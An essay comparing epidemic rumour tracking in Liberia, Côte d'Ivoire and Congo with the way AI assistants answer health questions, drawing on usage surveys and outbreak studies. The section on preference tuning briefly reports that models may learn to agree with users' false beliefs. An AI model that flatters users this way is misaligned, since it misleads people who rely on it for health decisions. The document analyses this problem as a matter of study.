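# What epidemic rumour management teaches about AI assistants as sources of health information

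## Rumours, epidemics and health questions put to AI assistants

In rumour management, public health workers collect the claims that circulate about a disease during an epidemic, find out which are true, answer the harmful ones and learn whom people believe. Ministries and aid organisations developed the practice in outbreaks of Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and other diseases. Many people now take similar questions to AI assistants, which are general-purpose conversational programs built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They ask whether a remedy works, whether a vaccine is dangerous or whether they should see a doctor. In both cases, a worried person gets a health claim from a source that may be wrong and acts on it before any expert has checked it.

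### Rumour, misinformation and disinformation

A rumour is an unverified claim that people pass around while trying to make sense of an uncertain situation. It may be true or false. Misinformation is a false or misleading claim, regardless of the intent of the person sharing it. Disinformation is a false claim that someone spreads knowing it is false. The same claim can be all three at different times, because the labels depend on what people know about it and who is spreading it.

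The COVID-19 pandemic provides examples of rumour, misinformation and disinformation. *Real-Time Tracking of COVID-19 Rumors Using Community-Based Methods in Côte d'Ivoire* (Tibbels, Dosso and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot in which hotline operators and 20 trained residents of two cities wrote down what they heard people say about the disease. One entry from June 2020 held that the virus came from a laboratory. Nobody in the project could settle that, so it was a rumour in the strict sense. In Iran, early in 2020, people told each other that drinking alcohol would prevent or treat infection, and 800 people died of methanol poisoning over the same period. That was misinformation, and many of those who passed it on presumably meant to help. The nearest Ivorian example of disinformation is the pandemic money scam, in which the swindler knows the offer is false but a relative who forwards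 it does not. Hotline operators flagged these scams so that project staff could alert the police.

The Ivorian team counted only claims that it could not verify or knew to be false. That suits a programme meant to correct misinformation, but it leaves out rumours that are true. Tibbels and colleagues point out that stories about abuse by aid workers, or about secret trials of medicines without consent, may later prove true.

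### Why epidemics breed rumours

During an epidemic, mistakes can do serious harm and people have few facts to go on. In the first weeks of a new disease, nobody may know how it spreads or what helps against it, and official advice changes as doctors learn more. People look for information more than usual in emergencies, according to *Rumor surveillance methods in outbreaks* (Salehinejad, Jangipour Afshar and Borhaninejad, 2021), and if the authorities have none to give, people ask each other. During an Ebola outbreak, a rumour spread online that salty water gave protection, and several people died.

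The Ivorian log gives some idea of what information people lacked. The pilot began on 1 March 2020, ten days before the country's first COVID-19 case, and gathered 1,757 submissions in six months. The most common subjects included home and herbal remedies, the severity of the illness, the government's measures, and whether the virus existed. In those months, doctors had no vaccine and few proven treatments to offer, and most people could not check the case counts themselves.

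Two American psychologists, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, had put this pattern into a formula in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947):

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign "~" means "varies with". Allport and Postman multiplied the two factors because a rumour needs both. The price of camels in Afghanistan may be obscure to Americans, but it does not matter to most of them, so they spread no rumours about it. People also don't spread rumours about a serious matter when everyone has seen and accepted the facts. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, whereas a sum would still predict rumour. Multiplying the factors also means that a given cut in ambiguity removes more rumour when the subject matters more. A health ministry cannot make Ebola unimportant,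 but it can reduce ambiguity by saying early and plainly what it knows.

People may not believe the ministry, however. *World War II rumor clinics helped America battle wild gossip* describes three sources of ambiguity that Allport and Postman identified: there may be no news, people may distrust the news they get, or they may be unwilling to accept the facts in it. More bulletins help when there is no news, but they may do nothing about distrust or unwillingness to accept the facts.

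The formula is weak as a measurement and is best read as a reminder to look for importance and ambiguity. Allport and Postman did not derive it from counts of rumours; they adapted it from earlier work by the psychologist Douglas McGregor on how people make predictions. Importance and ambiguity have no units, and "amount of rumour" could mean the number of different stories, of people who have heard one, or of retellings. Survey ratings do not solve the problem, because the choice of scale can change which topic is predicted to produce more rumour. Suppose people rate both factors from 1 to 5, and one topic gets 5 for importance and 1 for ambiguity while another gets 2 for both. The products are 5 and 4, so the first topic should produce more rumour. If the same answers are put on a scale from 0 to 4, the products become 0 and 1, which reverses the order. The formula also does not predict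 the content of rumours. Of 1,000 rumours that researchers gathered in the United States in the summer of 1942, about 66% set one group against another, 25% expressed fear and 2% expressed a wish, and no value of i or a would have predicted that mixture.

While Allport and Postman treated rumour as a quantity, R, that rises and falls, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani was more interested in what people are doing when they pass a rumour on. In *Improvised News* (1966) he described rumour as collective problem-solving. People in an unclear situation pool what they have seen and heard, try out explanations, and drop those that seem not to fit. *Rumors Have Rules*, an essay published in both American Scientist and Issues in Science and Technology, recounts a case from Washington state. Residents of Bellingham found small pits in their car windscreens and blamed vandals, then wondered about sand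 fleas and cosmic rays, and finally settled on fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. Within a week people around Seattle, 145 kilometres away, were finding pits too. People reasoned in a fairly orderly way, but each new report came from someone who had just been told to look. The essay also credits Shibutani with the idea that low trust in official information feeds rumour. On this view, people who pass on a rumour in an epidemic are partly asking a question, and a health worker who only marks the rumour false has not answered them.

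### The infodemic and the objection to it

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the word "infodemic" for an outbreak's excess of true and false information, which people find hard to tell apart. The American commentator David Rothkopf had coined the word in 2003, during the SARS epidemic. Some researchers take the comparison with disease quite literally and estimate how "infectious" a claim is, much as epidemiologists do for a virus.

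The objection is that the word treats distrust as a disease. People who suspect the health ministry often have reasons to, whereas a virus infects people regardless of what they think. Tibbels and colleagues warn that sorting rumours into fact and falsehood risks an "overly biomedical or colonial framing" and can hide how a community understands its experience. One rumour in Côte d'Ivoire was that the government was inflating case numbers to collect money from the WHO. An accurate case count would correct the number but would not address the suspicion about the money.

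The metaphor does encourage agencies to count claims and act early, but they can do both without treating the speaker as a patient. To decide which rumours deserved a response, the Ivorian team asked five questions about each. Only one was whether fact-checkers had found the claim false. The other four were whether believing it would lead to physical harm, obstacles to care, loss of trust in health workers, or stigma.

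### How an AI assistant produces a health answer

An AI assistant produces its answers in several stages rather than looking them up in a store of checked medical facts, and errors can enter at each stage.

To build an AI assistant, a company first collects an enormous quantity of text, including web pages, books and scientific articles, and trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). After "the main symptom of cholera is watery", a trained model gives "diarrhoea" a high probability. To predict well across so much text, the model has to learn a great deal of medicine, but it also learns from forum posts and advertisements for miracle cures. The training data stop at a certain date, so the model on its own has no information about outbreaks that began later.

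The company then tunes the model towards answers that people prefer. In the usual method, raters compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. At this stage the assistant acquires its helpful tone, its habit of recommending a doctor and its refusal of some requests. But raters can mistake fluency for accuracy, and they tend to like answers that agree with them. The model may therefore learn to agree with a false belief that the user has stated.

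Many assistants can also search the web. The program turns the question into search queries, fetches pages and adds passages from them to the text the model uses to produce its answer. For a new outbreak, this is the most important step because it can bring in guidance that a health ministry issued the day before. It can also bring in equally recent rumours, which may outnumber official guidance in the first days of an outbreak.

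Finally, the model writes the answer token by token, usually with some randomness, so the same question can draw different replies. Everything in the conversation affects the answer, including the user's wording. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives an example from a University of Oxford trial with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Two volunteers described the same kind of bleeding around the brain, with headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, which could be fatal advice. Newer models are much stronger, but their answers still depend on what the user tells them.

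### How many people ask, and what they ask

OpenAI, the company with the most users, has published the largest figures. According to its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day brought healthcare questions to ChatGPT in January 2026, and one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so in any given week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the weekly figure was over 300 million people by July. These are OpenAI's counts of its own traffic, and "healthcare" is broad enough to include questions about insurance bills.

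Independent surveys cover mainly the United States. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and over. About half of all adults used chatbots for any purpose, and half of those users had used them to try to find the cause of symptoms (Pew Research Center 2026, detailed results).

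| Reason for using a chatbot | All US adults | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 28% | 55% |
| To find the cause of symptoms | 25% | 50% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% | 44% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% | 43% |
| To learn more about a diagnosis | 22% | 42% |
| To understand lab results | 20% | 39% |
| To ask about something uncomfortable to discuss | 18% | 35% |
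| To decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | 29% |

Regular use of AI tools for health questions is growing quickly. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults consulted them at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. The share who never did so fell from 63% to 41% over the same period. Health care providers are still a much more common source of health information. In an October 2025 Pew survey reported by PBS, about 85% of adults got health information from providers at least sometimes, compared with about 20% from chatbots.

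Conversation logs are better evidence of what people ask AI assistants than surveys, which rely on memory. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, researchers analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that adult volunteers in the United States shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2%, more than any of the other 27 subjects, and its share peaked at around five and six in the morning. The figure rose to 22% when they counted every conversation that touched on health, including emotional support. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) examined over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, in nearly one in five of these, people described their own symptoms, asked about their test results or sought help managing their conditions. None of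 these sources counts questions about epidemics separately, so the number of people who ask an assistant about an outbreak near them is unknown.

### The question, and the limits of the comparison

In another poll, KFF found that people who often use social media or AI for health information are more likely to endorse vaccine myths. The assistants may have passed on the myths, but it is just as possible that people who doubt vaccines avoid doctors and ask an assistant instead, or that social media accounts for the whole difference. We still need to know when an AI assistant corrects a false health belief, when it spreads one, and what monitoring would reveal the harm early.

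Research on rumours applies only partly to AI assistants. A rumour changes as it passes from person to person, and others can overhear it, which is how the Ivorian residents picked up so many. An assistant's answer goes to one person in private. If it is wrong, no one else is there to object, and the user seldom checks. In the Rutgers data, users asked for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations; there is no comparable figure for health. The crowds Shibutani described pooled what their members had noticed, but an assistant doesn't normally do this for its users. It can, however, give millions of people the same mistake in the same week, and the company can correct it for all of them at once.

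Access to the evidence also differs. The Ivorian team had to train people to listen for rumours and collected 1,757 reports in six months. An AI company holds more health conversations from a single day than the total number of reports any rumour tracker has ever collected, but a health ministry cannot read them. The two bodies of evidence also cover mostly different people. The usage figures describe Americans with access to a phone or computer, while many of the best-documented epidemic rumours spread by word of mouth in countries where, according to Tibbels and colleagues (2021), often less than a quarter of the population actively used social media.

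## The text-message rumour tracker in Liberia, 2014–2015

Liberia reported its first Ebola cases on 30 March 2014, and its epidemic peaked in late September. By March 2016, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had together recorded 28,616 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and more than 11,300 deaths. The disease was new to West Africa. To stop it, responders had to persuade people to hand sick relatives over to strangers in protective suits and to stop washing the bodies of their dead. The first things people heard about Ebola made this harder.

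### Messages that stressed death

Early messages presented Ebola as an incurable killer. Many communities reacted with intense mistrust, resistance and fear, according to *Ebola Outbreak, Liberia* (2015), a review by ACAPS, which analyses humanitarian crises. Officials wanted people to take the disease seriously, but calling it incurable gave patients little reason to go to a treatment centre. For *Qualitative Review of Organizational Responses to Rumors* (2021), Brandt, Katalenich and Seal interviewed people who had worked on the response, and several said that talk of near-certain death had led families to hide cases. A Liberian staff member recalled that many people ran away early on but relaxed once they heard that treatment could save them.

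The same message turned people against survivors. Fluck (2019), in *Managing Misinformation in a Humanitarian Context*, a handbook for the media development organisation Internews, quotes a rumour from the outbreak: "Anyone leaving the treatment centre alive is a ghost." The speaker's reason was that the government had said Ebola kills. The rumour followed reasonably well from that warning, so repeating the warning would only have strengthened it. ACAPS credits the return of survivors and later information campaigns with persuading communities that early care improved the chances of survival.

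Early campaigns also put too much emphasis on bushmeat and too little on infection from other people, which was the greater risk. When cases appeared in Monrovia, the capital, in July 2014, newspaper coverage often focused on supposed cures, with little about prevention. In November, Internews counted more than 300 messaging systems in the three countries. Organisations had never tested many of the messages on their intended audience, and people sometimes drew a false conclusion from several accurate messages combined.

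Almost all of this information went out to the public, and responders had no regular way to learn what people thought of it. An international worker in Liberia told Brandt and colleagues that officials at first laughed off the rumours and did not foresee how much the rumours would deter people from seeking care. Gillespie, Obregon and colleagues (2016), in *Social Mobilization and Community Engagement Central to the Ebola Response*, surveyed 53 people who had worked on the epidemic, most of them for UNICEF. The respondents ranked rumour tracking among the five hardest tasks of late 2014 and among the five that improved most in early 2015.

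### How DeySay worked

Internews built its tracker, DeySay, with UNICEF, the Liberian National Red Cross Society and the aid organisation Project Concern International. The name comes from the way people introduce a rumour in Liberian English. Fluck lists four functions of a rumour tracker: to record which rumours are circulating, to check them, to share accurate answers, and to pass on what the community says to aid agencies. In practice, staff also have to prioritise rumours and review whether the answers worked.

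Hundreds of health workers, aid staff and volunteers across Liberia could report rumours they heard by texting a hub in Monrovia. They used a short code, a brief phone number supplied by UNICEF that was free to text. Staff at the hub read the messages on a dashboard and looked for patterns by topic and place. Medical and cultural experts then checked the rumours. Both were needed because, for example, a doctor could say whether the bleach that health workers sprayed carried the virus, but explaining why people believed it did required someone who knew the community.

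The hub then sent details of the rumour to journalists in the area concerned. It also produced two weekly newsletters, one for the Liberian media and one for aid agencies, and radio hosts based programmes on them. In a March 2015 survey cited by ACAPS, 93% of respondents said they had first learned about Ebola from the radio. Internews also trained and mentored journalists, because they could still turn a correct answer from the hub into a misleading broadcast.

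Internews also planned to alert local teams so that they could go door to door. Frankel's *Until we get to zero* (2015), an April progress report for donors, describes this as still to come, while *Combating Rumors About Ebola* (Johns Hopkins Center for Communication Programs, 2021) describes it as having happened. Neither gives a measured time between a text message and its answer. Internews aimed to work as close to real time as possible. A direct alert could reach a radio station the same day, but a journalist who relied on the newsletter might wait a week.

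Fluck dates the project from October 2014, but Internews did not officially launch the text-message system, DeySay, until March 2015. The rumours in Internews's published dataset run from 27 March to 21 September 2015, beginning six months after the epidemic peaked. Liberia first reached zero cases that May. We can therefore learn little from DeySay about how a tracker performs while an epidemic is growing quickly.

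### One rumour through the cycle

Frankel's report includes a rumour from 4 March 2015, shortly before those records begin. A child at a public school in rural northern Liberia, near the border with Guinea, had a high fever. The school followed the Ebola rules and called an ambulance. When it arrived, pupils panicked and ran, and parents began phoning each other. By the time the story reached Sanniquellie, a town 35 kilometres to the south, it had become a rumour that children were being vaccinated in schools and then taken to hospital by ambulance. Within the hour, parents across the region were pulling their children out of class.

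Verifying the story meant separating what had happened from what parents had inferred. The ambulance and the sick child were real. Vaccination was also in the news, because an Ebola vaccine trial had begun in Monrovia on 31 January and a routine vaccination campaign for young children had started two days later. Internews had foreseen the confusion and, in the first issue of its media newsletter in early February, urged journalists to explain that the routine vaccines had nothing to do with the trial.

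This rumour deserved priority because parents were already acting on it and the large schools of Ganta were another 35 kilometres down the road. Local radio stations learned of the panic and broadcast what had really happened, and health teams then visited the schools. The rumour stopped before it reached Ganta. Frankel credits the quick response, which is plausible, though parents who found their children unharmed may have calmed down without it.

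A proper review would then have examined why an ambulance at a school frightened people so much, and whether schools should explain the fever procedure to parents in advance, since the next feverish child could otherwise set off the same rumour. Internews wanted DeySay to make this kind of response routine, especially for rumours that began far from the capital. Most aid organisations had their offices in the capital.

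### What the text messages and the media contained

George Washington University's *Ebola Risk Communication Project in Liberia* (2016) examined all 1,404 entries in the tracker's database. Of these, 1,187 had a sender and a date but no message. Another 33 were not rumours, and 49 were unintelligible or consisted of a single word, such as "death". That left 135 usable messages containing 142 rumours, which is few for a network of hundreds of people.

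The messages were still informative. The largest group, 40 rumours, concerned new Ebola cases, including a suspected patient awaiting a test at the government hospital in Tubmanburg. Such a report may well be true, so the right response is to check whether there is a patient. In Salala, people said that anyone who reported a sick neighbour would be blamed if the neighbour died. Health officials could use that message directly because it explained why people were not reporting cases.

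The same researchers coded 745 articles from three newspapers and 124 radio recordings. For the newspapers, they picked eight weekdays at random from each month between March 2014 and March 2015 and took up to three Ebola articles from each issue. Six trained coders recorded which rumours appeared, among many other things. On the test samples, the coders agreed with each other 85% to 99% of the time. The radio recordings mentioned 103 rumours, which differed sharply from those in the text messages.

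| Rumour | In text messages (142 in all) | On radio (103 in all) |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola is not real | 1 | 40 |
| Treatment units are just a place to die | 2 | 19 |
| The Ebola vaccine trial and routine vaccines are the same thing | 1 | 10 |
| The vaccine trial is being used to infect people | 8 | 3 |
| People are profiting from Ebola | 22 | 2 |

The dates probably explain part of the difference, since few Liberians can have doubted by mid-2015 that Ebola existed. Broadcasters also choose their subjects. It is easier to explain on air that a disease is real than to discuss who is making money from it, and several responders in Brandt and colleagues' study thought the rumour about profit was partly true. Anyone who had judged public concerns from the radio alone would have largely missed that rumour.

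*Rumor Spread and Control During the West African Ebola Epidemic in Liberia* (Turner, Lisse and colleagues, 2022) used this material to examine how rumours spread and how the media handled them. The study found more rumours in newspapers than on radio, but radio programmes were more likely to identify them as rumours. In the 2016 analysis, about 88% of radio mentions were labelled as rumours. However, the radio sample included three programmes that public health funders had paid for to deal with Ebola, so it does not represent ordinary Liberian broadcasting.

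Over time, rumours and refutations in the media increased at a similar rate, and by the end of 2015 the media were dealing quickly with new rumours. This is only weak evidence that the tracker helped journalists. The coders counted a rumour whenever someone mentioned it, even to deny it, so each refutation tended to add to both totals.

Turner and colleagues also conclude that DeySay "accurately predicted rumors before they appeared" on radio and in newspapers. This is hard to accept as it stands, because their sample ends in March 2015, the month of the official launch, and Internews's published records start on 27 March. Unless the researchers also had earlier test messages, the tracker had only a few days to pick up rumours before the media did.

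A longer lead would have been useful as a warning, but it would show only that health workers heard rumours before journalists reported them. Neither study measured the tracker's effect, which would have required comparing areas with and without it, or asking listeners what they believed before and after a broadcast. The programme that funded DeySay also funded the 2016 analysis, which is another reason to be careful with the analysis's claim that the tracker "went a long way" in dealing with rumours.

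### Most answers came in person

Brandt and colleagues found that formal trackers played a small part in the daily work. Between September 2019 and June 2020 they interviewed 34 people who had worked on the epidemic, 14 in Liberia, 16 in Sierra Leone and four in both. Only 13 described a formal system for identifying rumours. Several others did not know their country had one, although the systems were national.

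Most heard and answered rumours in conversation, whether in community meetings, at treatment centres or on the street. People put their questions to whichever member of staff they met. One local employee of an organisation that promoted small businesses often had to answer questions about Ebola. Brandt and colleagues warn that staff without checked information may give answers that make a rumour worse.

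Performers in a Liberian drama group invited questions from the audience, wrote down those that came from hearsay, and sent them to a sponsor such as UNICEF, which supplied the facts. This was slower than answering from the stage, but it meant the performers did not have to guess the answers.

Talking in person also allowed people to object. Several interviewees thought call-in radio programmes worked better than other broadcasts for the same reason. Gillespie and colleagues add that rural responders could often settle a local rumour at a meeting with village leaders, but a false story that had spread widely in a city was very hard to correct.

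Responders had to change their practices to address some rumours. When people said that burial teams were filling body bags with rocks, one organisation put a transparent panel in the bags so that families could see the face. Treatment centres also gave families more chances to see patients, and one international worker in Liberia thought this probably did more to build trust than communication had. In Sierra Leone, people said that health workers were spreading Ebola, and some infections had in fact occurred in health facilities. "You can't message your way out of something like that," one worker said, and the main response was better infection control.

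The interviewees were recalling events from four to six years earlier, and the researchers reached them mostly through their own professional networks. Staff of large international organisations are overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence of what responders tried, but the belief that clearer bags or longer visits reduced rumours rests on the impressions of the people who introduced them.

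### The COVID-19 tracker in Côte d'Ivoire

Five years later, the Ivorian pilot collected about twelve times as many submissions as DeySay had usable rumours, in roughly the same number of months. It relied on fewer people but trained them more. Tibbels and colleagues gave their 20 residents a two-day workshop and some mobile phone credit. The residents reported a rumour by WhatsApp every time they heard it, as close to word for word as they could. Each wrote to the project separately, since a group chat would have spread the rumours among them. The residents provided 70% of the submissions, and the hotline operators provided the rest.

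Operators entered each item in a database with its date, district and source, and gave it one or more topic codes, such as "modes of transmission". Data managers checked all the coding. Every three days, they read the new submissions together and condensed them into belief statements. Hundreds of remarks eventually became a list of 20 statements that a committee could use. For example, the statement "COVID is spreading through contaminated masks" covered a caution from Abidjan in April 2020 to use only locally made masks.

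The managers then applied their five questions about falsehood and possible harm. A national working group on risk communication met weekly and made the final choice, giving priority to rumours that were timely, had been reported by several people and could hurt someone. DeySay's newsletters also picked out critical rumours, but the Ivorian team published its criteria, so outsiders can see why only some rumours got an answer.

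In their public messages, the Ivorian team gave the correct information without restating the rumour. A radio spot that denies a story about contaminated masks also spreads it to listeners who have never heard it. The team preferred to address the worry behind the story and to show people wearing masks. When many submissions claimed that COVID-19 did not exist, the project added messages saying that it did and that it threatened everyone. When people seemed afraid of clinics, the project broadcast a spot about a safe visit to a health centre. The drawback is that someone who already believes the rumour may not notice that the message answers it. Trials of corrections, such as those on Zika and yellow fever in Brazil, test whether such messages change beliefs.

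The radio stations reported a reach of 3.6 million people, but that figure doesn't measure how many believed what they heard, and the project had no money for a formal evaluation. The residents' motivation waned until a few people were sending most of the rumours, and the hotline operators struggled to keep up with the volume. Residents also asked for regular updates so that they could answer their neighbours themselves. The project had prepared them mainly to report rumours, but they had also become a source of information.

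### Which steps an AI developer could reproduce

Both trackers separated hearing rumours, checking them and answering them. A health worker could report a rumour without knowing whether it was true, and a broadcaster could wait until someone had checked it before answering. An AI assistant normally replies within seconds, before anyone has checked a new claim. This does little harm when the claim is old, because the assistant can draw on what doctors already know. For example, they know enough to say that drinking cucumber water will not eliminate the COVID-19 virus.

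The school rumour would have been different because only the staff and the local health team knew what the ambulance was doing at the school. If a parent in Sanniquellie had asked a present-day assistant whether ambulances were taking vaccinated children away, a web search might have found only posts by other parents. The assistant could have said, correctly, that routine vaccines do not cause Ebola, but that would not have explained why the ambulance was there.

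Hearing rumours is the step a developer could reproduce most easily. Internews counts a question of the form "is it true that…?" as a rumour, and AI assistants receive such questions all day. A company could group them by subject and place, much as the Ivorian team did. But users have not agreed to act as reporters, and the company would have to protect their identities. A model could also apply the five Ivorian questions to far more claims than a committee can, if people check its answers.

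Checking is much harder to reproduce. Software can compare a claim with published guidance, but someone has to telephone the hospital in Tubmanburg to learn whether it has a suspected case. A developer would need an arrangement with health ministries and local organisations that have enough staff to make those calls during an emergency. In the meantime, the assistant could do roughly what the Liberian drama group did. It could tell the user that it had found no confirmation, give the precautions that make sense whether or not the rumour is true, and name a hotline or clinic that might know. This is less satisfying than a confident answer, so developers who train models on users' preferences would have to make sure the training does not penalise it.

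An AI company can pass on a checked answer without waiting for a weekly newsletter, but it has more trouble reaching people who asked the day before. A radio station can broadcast a correction to the same listeners, while an assistant generally has to wait for the user to come back. The Ivorian rule against restating rumours matters less in a private conversation, because the user has already heard the claim and needs to know which claim the answer is about.

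The transparent panel in the body bag let families who suspected that the bags contained rocks see a face. For that to happen, their suspicion had to reach the people who ordered the bags. An AI assistant could have told a thousand families that the bags did not contain rocks, and perhaps some would have believed it, but an ordinary chatbot conversation would not have passed their suspicion on to those people.

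## Door-to-door canvassers in Monrovia and the question of whom people trust

Many Liberians would not have believed an accurate answer about Ebola from their government, however quickly it reached them. In a survey of Monrovia in December 2014, 38% of residents recalled thinking in July that Ebola was "a lie just so the government could get money" from foreign donors. Liberians had lived through a civil war in which the state attacked civilians, and then through years of corruption that had few consequences for the officials involved. Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020), in *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*, used the survey to study the government's door-to-door campaign. They concluded that the campaign raised compliance and trust, and that residents believed the canvassers because residents could hold them to account.

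### From ministry staff to neighbours

When the campaign began in June 2014, the Ministry of Health sent its own staff door to door. Residents met them with disbelief and sometimes violence. According to one rumour, the government was sending strangers to poison wells. A social worker for the city recalled several fruitless rounds of visits before officials decided to let people from each community speak to residents instead.

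The government recruited these volunteers through fliers in markets, radio advertisements and word of mouth. Many had already organised some response of their own. They attended a one- or two-day workshop, received a T-shirt, vest or badge, and took responsibility for part of their own community, often a block of 50 to 300 people. They explained the symptoms, told people where to get care and urged them to accept the control measures, including burial by government teams and a ban on public gatherings. Most also reported suspected cases to a supervisor. The government paid them nothing for most of the crisis.

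### Comparing neighbours with neighbours

For the December survey, interviewers went to 78 randomly chosen communities, picked 20 households in each and spoke to one adult per household. About 95% of those they approached took part. The researchers added the question about visits partway through, so the main analysis covers 1,188 of the 1,572 respondents. About 40% of these 1,188 said that government health workers had visited them in the previous five months to talk about Ebola.

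The canvassers had tried to reach every household but missed many. Tsai and colleagues treated this as nearly a matter of chance and estimated, for each outcome:

Y = α + βG + θX + ε

Y is a person's answer, such as whether they trust the Ministry of Health. G is 1 if a government canvasser had visited them and 0 if not. The baseline α differs for each community, so the equation compares people with their neighbours rather than with residents of a better organised district. X covers sex, age, education, income, religion, household size, voting in 2011 and visits from aid organisations, and ε is the remaining variation. β, the main estimate of interest, is the difference in answers associated with a government canvasser's visit. The same regressions also estimate the difference associated with visits from aid organisations.

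| Outcome | Government canvasser visited | Aid organisation visited |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of Ebola (scale from 0 to 1) | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Uses hand sanitiser daily | +10 points | +7 points |
| Support for disputed control measures (0 to 1) | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Attended a banned gathering in the past two weeks | −10 points | +3 points (could be chance) |
| Trusts the Ministry of Health | +9 points | 0 |
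| Trust in government generally (0 to 1) | +0.07 | +0.01 (could be chance) |

The largest difference was in support for burial by health workers, which was 26 percentage points higher among residents who had received a government visit. These residents were also 11 points more likely to support cremation, which many Liberians believed would deny the dead a peaceful afterlife. But the visited residents broke the curfew about as often as their neighbours, and they thought no better of the ministry's ability to provide good care. Only 27% of the sample trusted the ministry, so even after a nine-point gain, most of the people visited did not trust it.

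The visits were not assigned at random, so people who already trusted the government may have been more willing to open the door, or more likely to remember who had visited. The best evidence against this comes from March 2015, when interviewers reinterviewed 610 of the respondents. Those who had trusted the government in December were no more likely than others to report a new visit over the winter. Trust in the ministry rose about 10 points more among people who reported a new visit than among the rest, although that estimate is imprecise.

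The paper's sensitivity analysis is less reassuring than the text suggests. It estimates how large the effects would be if the two groups also differed in ways the survey missed. All the effects hold under the usual standard for such tests. A stricter standard assumes that hidden differences matter as much as all the measured ones together. According to the text, the effects still exclude zero under this standard, but the appendix's figures include zero for six of the eight outcomes. The exceptions are general trust in government and support for everyday laws. The compliance figures also rely on what people told an interviewer, and someone who had recently heard from a canvasser that gatherings were illegal may have been less willing to admit attending one.

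### Why residents might have believed the canvassers

To find out how the campaign worked, the researchers interviewed about 80 people in 40 communities between March and May 2015. They explain its effect by source accountability, meaning that listeners can watch messengers and punish them for false messages. The canvassers lived among the people they advised. If they had been taking money to spread Ebola, as rumours alleged, their neighbours would have seen new possessions. One canvasser answered such an accusation by asking, "would I still be wearing slippers?"

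Neighbours could also retaliate, and some canvassers deliberately made this easier. A man in the West Point slum walked residents to his house so they would know where to find him. Another wrote his phone number on walls all over the community. Someone knowingly spreading a false message would have good reason not to share these details, so listeners could take them as evidence of honesty. In MIT's *How door-to-door canvassing slowed an epidemic*, Tsai compared the canvassers to "guarantors for a loan" because they vouched for a government with little credibility.

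In West Point, volunteers from a local school charity, More than Me, had won residents over by September. When the volunteers put on ministry vests in October, residents became afraid and tried to throw water on them. The volunteers then wore the charity's T-shirt three days a week and the vest on the other four, so residents could see that the same people were doing the same work.

A simpler explanation is that people listen to those they know. In *Contextualizing Risk Perception and Trust in the Community-Based Response*, a Liberian from Lofa County recalled being able to advise people about treatment units because "most of them knew me". Tsai and colleagues reply that only 30% of the Monrovia residents who received a visit already knew their canvasser, and that many canvassers faced insults and stones at first. Familiarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, though 30% is enough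 for it to account for part of the effect. Their tables do not compare residents who knew their canvasser with those who did not, which would help show how much.

Better information cannot easily explain the rise in trust either. Visits from aid organisations raised knowledge nearly as much as government visits did, but did not change trust in the ministry. This also counts against contact alone as the explanation, because aid workers came to the door and talked too. The comparison is imperfect, however, because aid workers were not asking anyone to trust the ministry, so there was little reason for their visits to affect trust in it. Their visits were associated with somewhat more support for the control measures, which suggests that information or contact produced some of the larger effect that government visits had on that support.

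The failure of the ministry's own staff suggests that it mattered who did the visiting, but the timing and the arguments may have mattered too. The staff went out in the early summer, when many residents had seen no Ebola, while the volunteers did much of their work as deaths mounted. By then the volunteers also had good arguments. They could point out that doctors were dying too, and that a government killing people for money would hardly spend it on chlorine and buckets. One volunteer wrote down people's reasons for disbelief and asked the head of the Ebola response for facts to answer them. These arguments might have persuaded some people whoever made them.

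The interviews cannot show whether source accountability is why residents changed their minds, because the researchers spoke mainly to canvassers and other members of local Ebola task forces and lacked the resources to ask ordinary residents. Source accountability does fit the accounts well, and it explains some odd behaviour, such as writing a phone number on a wall. To test it, researchers would need to have some canvassers, chosen at random, leave an address and phone number while others gave the same message without them.

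### Trust and disbelief in eastern Congo

Trust was linked to behaviour in Monrovia apart from the canvassing. Blair, Morse and Tsai, in *Public health and public trust* (2017), found that residents with low trust in government were much less likely to take precautions against Ebola at home. Patrick Vinck, Phuong Pham and colleagues found something similar in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They surveyed 961 adults in Beni and Butembo in September 2018, a month after the authorities declared an Ebola outbreak there. Armed groups had been killing civilians in the region for years, and residents contrasted the state's failure to protect them with its sudden effort to fight Ebola.

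The Communication Initiative's *Institutional Trust and Misinformation in the Response to the 2018-19 Ebola Outbreak* reports that about 32% of the study's respondents trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and fewer trusted the provincial and national governments. On Ebola, 620 of the 961 respondents trusted health professionals to act in the public's interest, while 419 trusted the government to do so. About a quarter thought the outbreak was not real. Others accepted that it was real but thought someone had fabricated it for money or to destabilise the region, and 46% believed at least one of these three claims.

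About 91% of respondents thought that vaccines in general work, but only 66% thought that Ebola vaccines do, and 63% would have accepted one. Most of those who refused said that it was unsafe. Belief in the false claims and low trust were associated with lower odds of accepting the vaccine (an odds ratio of 0.22) and of seeking formal care (0.06). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 70% of one group would accept a vaccine, an odds ratio of 0.22 implies that about 34% of the other group would.

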